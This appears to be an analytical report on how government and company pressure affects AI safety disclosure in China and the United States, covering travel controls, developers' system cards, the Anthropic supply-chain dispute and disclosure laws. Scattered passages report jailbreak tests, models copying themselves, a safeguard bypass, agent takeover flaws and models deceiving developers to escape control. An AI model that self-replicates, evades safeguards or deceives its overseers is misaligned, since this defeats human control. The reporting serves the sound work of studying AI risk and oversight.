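These numbers are invented, and nobody has reported a case in which officials refused a trip because of a safety warning. The controls also suggest that officials consider these researchers hard to replace, which may make officials reluctant to punish a warning more severely than by refusing a trip.

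Travel controls can also block a warning that nobody has tried to suppress. Hong Kong prepared early for COVID-19 partly because mainland scientists had shared their suspicions privately. People pass on this sort of information to colleagues they trust, and they often meet those colleagues at conferences. AI researchers who must tell officials about every foreigner they meet have a reason to keep such conversations short, and the foreigners may be careful too. Video calls and e-mail can replace some of this contact, but people are unlikely to use them for anything they fear officials might intercept.

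### Disclosure before and after the first controls

A technical report explains how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. A system card also describes risks, tests and safeguards. The most important tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

Five leading Chinese developers published enough in 2024 and 2025 for a rough comparison around the first reported controls:

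| Developer | Before March 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Detailed reports on its V3 and R1 models, without dangerous-capability tests | A peer-reviewed paper on R1 with a safety evaluation |
| Alibaba | A short safety table for Qwen2, which the Qwen2.5 report dropped | No safety section in the Qwen3 report; separate models for filtering harmful text |
| Moonshot | No safety evaluation in the Kimi K1.5 report | A short section on attempts to make Kimi K2 misbehave |
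| Zhipu | A safety benchmark in the GLM-4 report | The same benchmark in the GLM-4.5 report |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Collections of harmful questions for testing models | A risk framework and dangerous-capability tests of many companies' models |

Risk reporting was therefore limited before the controls and grew a little afterwards at three of the five. None of the four companies' documents in the table describes a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Alibaba left out its safety table in December 2024, two months before the Journal's story.

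DeepSeek's case is the most informative because the company published two versions of the same work. The R1 paper of January 2025 mentioned safety training mainly to explain why the model refused some questions on a Chinese factual test. The version that *Nature* published that September rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and said that a separate filter made DeepSeek's service safer than the model alone. The journal's reviewers had asked for more information about safety, and DeepSeek supplied it six months after executives had reportedly restricted its employees' travel. Most of the tests checked for harmful or biased answers, which are easier to measure than help with a weapon.

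In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for caution and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It publicly reported that no model had crossed a red line, but that it could not rule out that most of them, including Chinese models, had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

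At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu missed the deadline, but so did the French company Mistral. The Paris summit ended about two and a half weeks before the first report of the travel advice.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, has graded developers on safety. It gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in the summer of 2025 and a D that December, when Alibaba received a D minus. Meta, an American company, received a D both times. The institute acknowledges that its grading favors practices, such as voluntary public reporting, that are less common among Chinese companies. The grades help show how much is missing from developers' safety practices, but not who or what caused the gaps.

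This evidence covers only the controls of early 2025. The approval rule that became public in May 2026 is much stricter, so it could have had a different effect. Developers might also have disclosed even more in 2025 without the controls.

### Why companies might say little without pressure

Competition is one explanation. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes money and specialists, and DeepSeek had only about 130 employees when it released R1. A company racing to match American models with less computing power than its rivals may prefer to use its money and staff for training. It may also worry that a frank list of its models' weaknesses would put off customers.

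Weak demand for safety evaluations probably matters more. DeepSeek added one when a journal asked for it, which suggests that few people whose approval it needed had asked before. Customers can see immediately whether a model writes good code, but few will choose a model because it was tested for biological weapons risks.

Chinese law also directs developers to report to the government rather than the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public and can influence opinion have had to submit a security assessment to the authorities. A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them about forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of rights, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tells developers to pay attention to the risk that a model could replicate itself or help with biological weapons, but sets no tests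 for either. A company can therefore send the government a long report and publish very little, and outsiders cannot check whether the company was frank with the government.

Some US companies also write short risk reports, so secrecy about travel can't explain short reports in general. American disclosure laws have begun to require more from the country's largest developers.

These explanations don't rule out official pressure. Slight pressure is enough to make a company leave out a warning it already had little commercial reason to publish. But reporting was sparse before the travel controls and has ordinary causes, so sparse reporting after 2025 is no evidence that the controls caused it.

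### Testing a model without the developer's help

All five developers have publicly released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of at least some of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test these models, so the developer's report matters less. Foreign investigators in Wuhan had no similar way to check the virology institute's records.

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at the American company Cisco tested it with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method for getting round a model's safeguards. R1 complied with all of them, Meta's largest open model with 96% and an OpenAI model with 26%. Cisco ran the test in January 2025, a month before the travel controls were reported, so the controls cannot have caused R1's weak safeguards. Meta's result also suggests that the weakness was common among open models rather than peculiar to China.

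In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek models on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a newer version of R1 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has a motive to make DeepSeek look bad, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants customers to choose American AI. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so sceptics in other countries can repeat the test.

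Outside testers can reduce the harm done by silence without persuading anyone to speak. In the earlier example of 100 reactors, 94 had no warning, and 14 of those, or about 15%, had faults that went unreported because of fear. If these were AI models and outside testers caught 70% of the 14 dangerous ones, about 4 would remain among the 84 models still without a warning, or 5%.

Outsiders who test open-weight models can still miss things. A company may keep its best model private or release it months after finishing it. Testers cannot learn about internal messages, accidents during training or engineers' opinions from the weights. They will also underestimate a model if they use it clumsily. Open weights make dangers easier for outsiders to find, but also easier for criminals to exploit, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

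China's government has so far supported open release. At the press conference where he declined to discuss Manus, Lin Jian said that China encourages open source to make AI more accessible. That policy may be narrowing. In late 2026, Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported that Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. The article does not say whether publishing weights online would count as an export.

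If it did, the proposal would create a stronger motive to hide a risk than anything in the travel rules. A developer that reported a model's skill at hacking would be giving evidence that the model was a controlled product. If the company had already released the weights, its staff might have violated export rules, which is one of the conditions for an exit ban. Unlike the approval rule, the proposal would make the penalty depend on what the test found, which would give developers a reason to understate capability in public or to avoid the test.

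### Public warnings from China

Under the controls, Chinese scientists have continued to warn about AI. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Alibaba had copied itself in 90% of trials, and one from Meta in 50%. They called self-replication a red line that AI had crossed. The models used software the researchers had supplied and only made a separate running copy, which is much easier than escaping across the internet. In March 2025, just after the first reports of travel controls, the team published a larger study in which 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. Fudan had posted the notice about prepublication review of papers on the origin of COVID-19, but its researchers still published an alarming result about a Chinese company's product.

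That July, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai and signed a statement calling on governments to keep advanced AI under human control. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field based in Canada. Travel controls did not prevent the meeting because the foreigners came to China. In November, a DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, said at a conference in Wuzhen, China, that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought AI companies should warn the public about which jobs would disappear first.

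Officials have encouraged some of this. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. A government framework published that September covers the danger of losing control of AI. During his contacts with President Trump in September 2026, Xi said that both countries had a "responsibility to ensure AI development under human control", according to a headline in the Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel*. In November, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that Chinese and US officials expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety around a summit in Shenzhen.

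This is good evidence that China has not silenced talk of AI risk, but weaker evidence about warnings the government would not like. A scientist who calls for human control of AI is repeating what the president has said, much as Sakharov's article on fallout suited Khrushchev in 1958. The harder case is an engineer who finds that an employer's new model can attack power stations and wants to say so before the launch. The Fudan studies are the closest example, but the researchers worked at a university and had no launch to delay.

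### A study that could measure the effect

The press reports describe whom the controls affect but don't measure what those people have stopped saying. The Business Times forecasts a further "chilling effect" on the technology industry. A useful study would have to separate three things: how dangerous the models are, how much developers know about the danger, and how much they disclose.

Because the weights are open, independent testers could examine each model released in, say, the two years around May 2026 and list its confirmed hazards. Coders who do not know the release date or the developer would then check whether the original report mentioned each hazard. As in the study of economists' abstracts, the estimate would be the change in reporting at developers under the approval rule minus the change at other developers.

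If disclosure fell from 30% to 20% at the companies under the rule and rose from 30% to 35% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be −15 percentage points. Using hazards that testers have confirmed prevents a company from looking secretive merely because its models are safe.

The study should make the same comparison for capabilities that nobody fears, such as translation. If companies became equally quiet about those, the likely cause would be competition or general secrecy. If they became quieter only about hazards, pressure to withhold warnings would be a much better explanation.

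The sample would be small, so only a large change would be detectable. With ten models in each of the four groups and ten hazards per model, the margin of error would be about 18 points, more than the effect in the example. The true margin would be larger, because a company that hides one hazard in a model probably hides others too.

Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. Officials have not published a list of the people or companies under the rule, and they reportedly add names over time, so some developers who seem unaffected may be under it. Foreign makers of open models are a safer comparison, but they face different markets and laws.

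Other events around the same time would make the effects of the travel rule hard to isolate. The Next Web reports that in late April 2026, a month before the approval rule became known, officials told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. New American limits on chips followed in November, and Gulf News reports that they have slowed some Chinese models. A company that loses investors or chips may cut its safety testing for reasons unrelated to travel.

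Researchers could get a larger sample by following individual AI scientists. Each month, they could record whether each scientist gives talks abroad, writes with foreign co-authors, signs public statements or publishes on safety, and compare people at companies under the rule with similar people at universities. Many Chinese academics already faced travel restrictions before 2025, so the rule should have changed less for them. But Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may now move abroad earlier in their careers. If the most outspoken leave first, those who stay will look more cautious even if nobody has changed their behaviour.

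Neither design would show what a silent engineer knew. To learn that, investigators would need a company's internal test results, its confidential filing with the regulator and its public report on the same model. If the test results and the filing described a danger that the public report omitted, the omission could not be an honest mistake. The investigators would still have to find out whether an official or a manager had removed it, or the engineer had left it out from fear.

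## American government pressure on AI developers and testers

In 2026 the American government tried to cut off Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from federal agencies and military contractors. This put pressure on a whole company, whereas China's exit bans and travel permits restrict individual researchers. At the same time, American states and the European Union were starting to require AI developers to report dangers they might prefer to keep quiet.

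### The Department of War's ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block any use.

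In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by e-mail that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 15 January 2026 he wrote that the limits were based on Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic was bargaining, but it was also telling the military what its product could not safely do.

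By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

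Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department switched to other suppliers. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, e-mailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

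If the department had only changed suppliers, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that all the bans together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had a reason to estimate high because it was suing, but even a much smaller loss would mean that the government had gone well beyond changing suppliers.

### Why two courts disagreed

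The department had based its designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed.

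Lin had strong evidence that publicity mattered. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for years while the department gave it a top secret clearance and praised its work. In the government's records, nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memorandum then listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. An official worried only about sabotage would have had little reason to mention the press.

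The government's best evidence is Hegseth's ultimatum, which he made two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied to a contract term. Amodei had also been warning about AI for years without being punished. On the government's view, Anthropic could have signed the contract and kept warning about AI. Lin doubted that signing would have helped, because the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said.

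Most likely, the refusal to sign triggered the punishment and the public quarrel made it harsher. A ban on all business with military contractors, including work unrelated to the military, does little to protect military systems. But no other company is known to have refused the same term quietly, so there is no such case to compare with this one.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. Lin's injunction therefore still blocks the wider bans, but the department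 can require contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

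### Did anyone disclose less?

The department wanted Anthropic to permit more uses of Claude. It did not ask the company to withdraw a test result or say that Claude was reliable. A developer could accept "all lawful uses" and still publish a system card full of warnings, although its lawyers might find it hard to defend the sale of a product it had called unfit for the job.

Anthropic itself continued to speak publicly. On 7 April it announced a new model, Mythos, and said it would release it only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. In June it published an essay on AI systems that might soon improve themselves. In an order of 8 April quoted by MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and found that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case.

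Lin's finding that the government's actions would chill speech doesn't contradict the appeals court. She had to decide whether such treatment would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness", a test that a plaintiff can meet even if it keeps speaking. The government did not dispute the point. Anthropic is also a poor guide to how other companies would behave, because it had built its reputation on safety and, from 26 March, a preliminary injunction protected it from much of the punishment.

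Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. They also defended its two limits on technical grounds. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they compared using today's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons to riding a child's tricycle on a motorway. Yet they were willing to sign their names, in a personal capacity. Their brief is good evidence that experts shared Anthropic's concerns, but their claim that others would keep quiet is only a prediction.

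Rivals changed what they agreed to supply. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor during a crisis, so his opinion is weak evidence about the deal, and it is no evidence that OpenAI withheld a finding. Nobody has published a comparison of companies' system cards from before and after February 2026, and neither Lin nor the employees identified any suppressed test result.

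The later stages of the case may discourage disclosure more than the original ban did. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. Lin had given this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. If refusals can help justify a designation, a developer that documents its model's refusals and odd behaviour gives officials evidence to use against it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the court for treating Anthropic's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy as part of the risk.

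In November a think tank close to President Trump urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that advanced AI poses to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). The argument came from a private group, so it isn't state pressure. But if a court accepted it, a company's warnings about AI could be used as evidence against it, and a company could avoid supplying that evidence by saying nothing.

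### The government's own testers

Federal AI testing takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute there. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested DeepSeek's models.

Two reports in the magazine Wired suggested that politics had affected this work. In March 2025 the magazine described a new agreement that NIST had sent to the institute's outside partners. In the earlier version, NIST had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted. In the new one, it dropped all three and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This evidence is good because the two texts can be compared directly. But the change does not show that anybody stopped a test, and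 researchers could have continued the same work under another name, like economists who avoid flagged words.

The second report, that August, was about a study that NIST never published. In October 2024, researchers spent two days in Virginia red-teaming AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do so, and found parts of NIST's risk guidelines too vague to apply. Wired's unnamed sources said NIST had held back this study and several other documents for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. If they were right, this was self-censorship, since the new officials had not yet taken office and could not have ordered it. One source added that it had been hard to publish papers even under President Biden, so slow internal review may explain part of the delay.

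CAISI has since published many findings about dangerous weaknesses, mostly in Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used American models mainly for comparison. It has also found serious faults in American products. In September 2025 it described flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user. OpenAI had already fixed the flaws, within one business day of hearing about them.

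This difference could reflect political preference, but it could also come from how CAISI gets access to the models. It can download an open Chinese model and test it without asking anyone, while it examines unreleased American models under voluntary agreements that protect the companies' secrets. A better test of CAISI's independence would be a bad result that an American developer did not want published, but no such case is publicly known.

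Even the existence of these agreements has been sensitive. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in 2026 the Commerce Department announced on a web page that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, and that officials soon took the page down. In June 2026 an executive order created a 30-day voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release, with classified tests and a promise of confidentiality. Some executives reportedly believe that officials now expect such access whether or not the law requires it. The government may learn much more about a model through this arrangement than anyone outside government does.

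### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all press developers to report on risk. The two state laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European rules on systemic risk are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold.

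| Law | What developers publish | What they tell officials | Protection for employees | Official powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries of risks from internal use | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
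| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports on new models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | New York's general whistleblower law | A new office in the state's financial regulator; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | A summary of training data | Risk assessments and serious incidents | The EU's general whistleblower law | Officials can demand documents, test the model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

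A voluntary European code of practice sets more precise deadlines, such as two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

These laws improve reporting to the government more than disclosure to the public. California exempts incident reports and employees' warnings from its public records law, and companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

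Most of the incidents that California requires AI developers to report involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm, so a company could have a worrying near miss and not have to report it to the state. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The protection for employees also has gaps. SB 53 specifically protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An engineer who notices the same danger while doing other work may have to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Neither law gives employees a general right to go to a newspaper.

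In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The concern about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but without a federal disclosure law, removing state disclosure laws would leave much of companies' reporting voluntary.

### Whether legal exposure brings candour or delay

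A legal duty to report incidents raises the expected cost of concealing them, but a report can also help people who want to sue. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that officials discover half of all concealed incidents. A $1 million fine would then add only $500,000 to the expected cost of concealment. The company would report only if it had other reasons, such as conscience or the damage a later scandal would do. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million, which would be more than enough to make it report if it expected regulators to impose the fine.

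Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred, so managers may hesitate to put an early suspicion in writing, or ask for one more investigation before they call it an incident. A short deadline for a provisional report, with no penalty for honest mistakes, would give them less reason to delay.

OpenAI was late in giving notice of a breach involving a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The delay fits the view that legal exposure makes companies cautious, but it would also fit a slow investigation, poor internal communication or real doubt about what had happened. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI's engineers first recognised the breach, when its lawyers heard about it and what they advised.

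In its inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, so it can compare their internal records with their public claims. That should discourage outright lies. But because the FTC punishes deceptive statements, a company can protect itself by saying less about safety or by being vaguer. Laws like SB 53 help because they require companies to publish something specific that the FTC or a state can check.

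OpenAI and Anthropic also published reports in 2026 on incidents involving their own AI systems, so fear of liability does not prevent all disclosure. Such a report is much better evidence of candour when nobody outside the company could have detected the failure. A company loses little by describing an incident that its victim is about to reveal, and it may gain by giving its own account first.

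### Employees and their employers' rules

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of speaking. Signing in large numbers is safer, as in Kuran's model, because an employer cannot easily punish a thousand people. An employee who reveals a particular test result is much more exposed than one who signs a letter expressing a shared opinion, since only a few colleagues may have seen the result.

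The pressure on such an employee often comes from the company. The A.V. Club's *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks* describes a contract clause that forbids researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to disparage Google even after they leave. The article relays a Washington Post story of November 2026 and is openly hostile to Google. Staff petitioned managers to remove the clause. Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has begun to omit the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

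The DeepMind clause resembles state pressure because a ban on disparagement, unlike ordinary confidentiality, penalises only criticism. However, no government imposed the clause. OpenAI had a similar dispute in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon released former staff from the promise.

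Governments can reduce this kind of pressure. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the employees it covers from making protected reports. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, a contract cannot stop workers from making disclosures that whistleblowing law protects. Some researchers may still keep quiet because they do not know about these protections or cannot afford a legal dispute with Google.

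Government pressure can be hard to distinguish from company pressure. After the Anthropic dispute, a company with large federal contracts might tell its staff to stop criticising military uses of AI because it feared the government, but the staff would experience this as a company rule. An investigator would have to find out when the rule began and whether companies without federal contracts had also adopted it.

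### Would a nationalized laboratory be more honest?

Few people expect the American government to seize OpenAI or Anthropic soon. According to the Cairo Review, government control is more likely to grow in stages. Officials would begin with reports and tests, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later move parts of the work into secure facilities. The government would take formal ownership only after those measures failed or a crisis occurred. Ownership would raise difficult questions about compensation and the constitution, and the government can get much of the control it wants without it.

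The prospect of state control could already affect what developers report. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that Anthropic accepted the main premise behind such control when it described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. A developer that wants to stay independent therefore has a motive to understate capability. But the essay also says that officials learning of a major advance too late could bring a government takeover closer.

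Suppose a company that frankly warns officials of a danger faces a 10% chance of a government takeover, while a company that hides the danger faces a 40% chance if officials find out and none if they don't. A company that cares only about its independence will hide the danger if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%. Testing before release can raise that chance, so it may make companies more honest even if the testers never publish anything.

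A dispute over another Anthropic model, Fable 5, suggests that officials can learn of a weakness without the developer telling them. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to the model because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud computing division had alerted officials. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited, and the government published no evidence. Other developers could conclude that they may lose a product if they admit a weakness, or that a cloud provider might report it if they stay silent.

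Supporters of more government control can argue that the state would evaluate risk reports better than a company does. Officials can compare results from every laboratory and combine them with secret intelligence. They can also receive details that would help criminals if published. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, so its scientists could recommend a delay without losing the market to a rival.

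Those advantages depend on which officials read the reports. Hegseth found Anthropic's concerns understandable but threatened the company because he wanted unrestricted access. A government laboratory under the same department would give its warnings to the customer waiting for the system. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it judged the fallout from its own tests, and the inspectors of the Soviet RBMK reactor long answered to the ministry that had designed it.

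Scientists in a national project would also lose some of the protection that private employment gives. Dean could publicly support a rival company against the government because Google paid his salary. In a national project, officials could classify the evidence and decide who could see it. The Oppenheimer hearing showed that they can also take away a prominent adviser's clearance. A researcher who resigned from the only advanced laboratory in the country would have nowhere else to do the same work. Competition with China might also replace the commercial race and keep up the pressure to avoid delays.

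Whether a programme reports honestly probably depends less on who owns it than on whether an inspector from outside can read its test results and question its staff. The inspector should not be responsible for the programme's deadlines or need its products. A private company can have such an inspector even if a government laboratory does not. The tests under the executive order of June 2026 are classified, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone acted on a warning.
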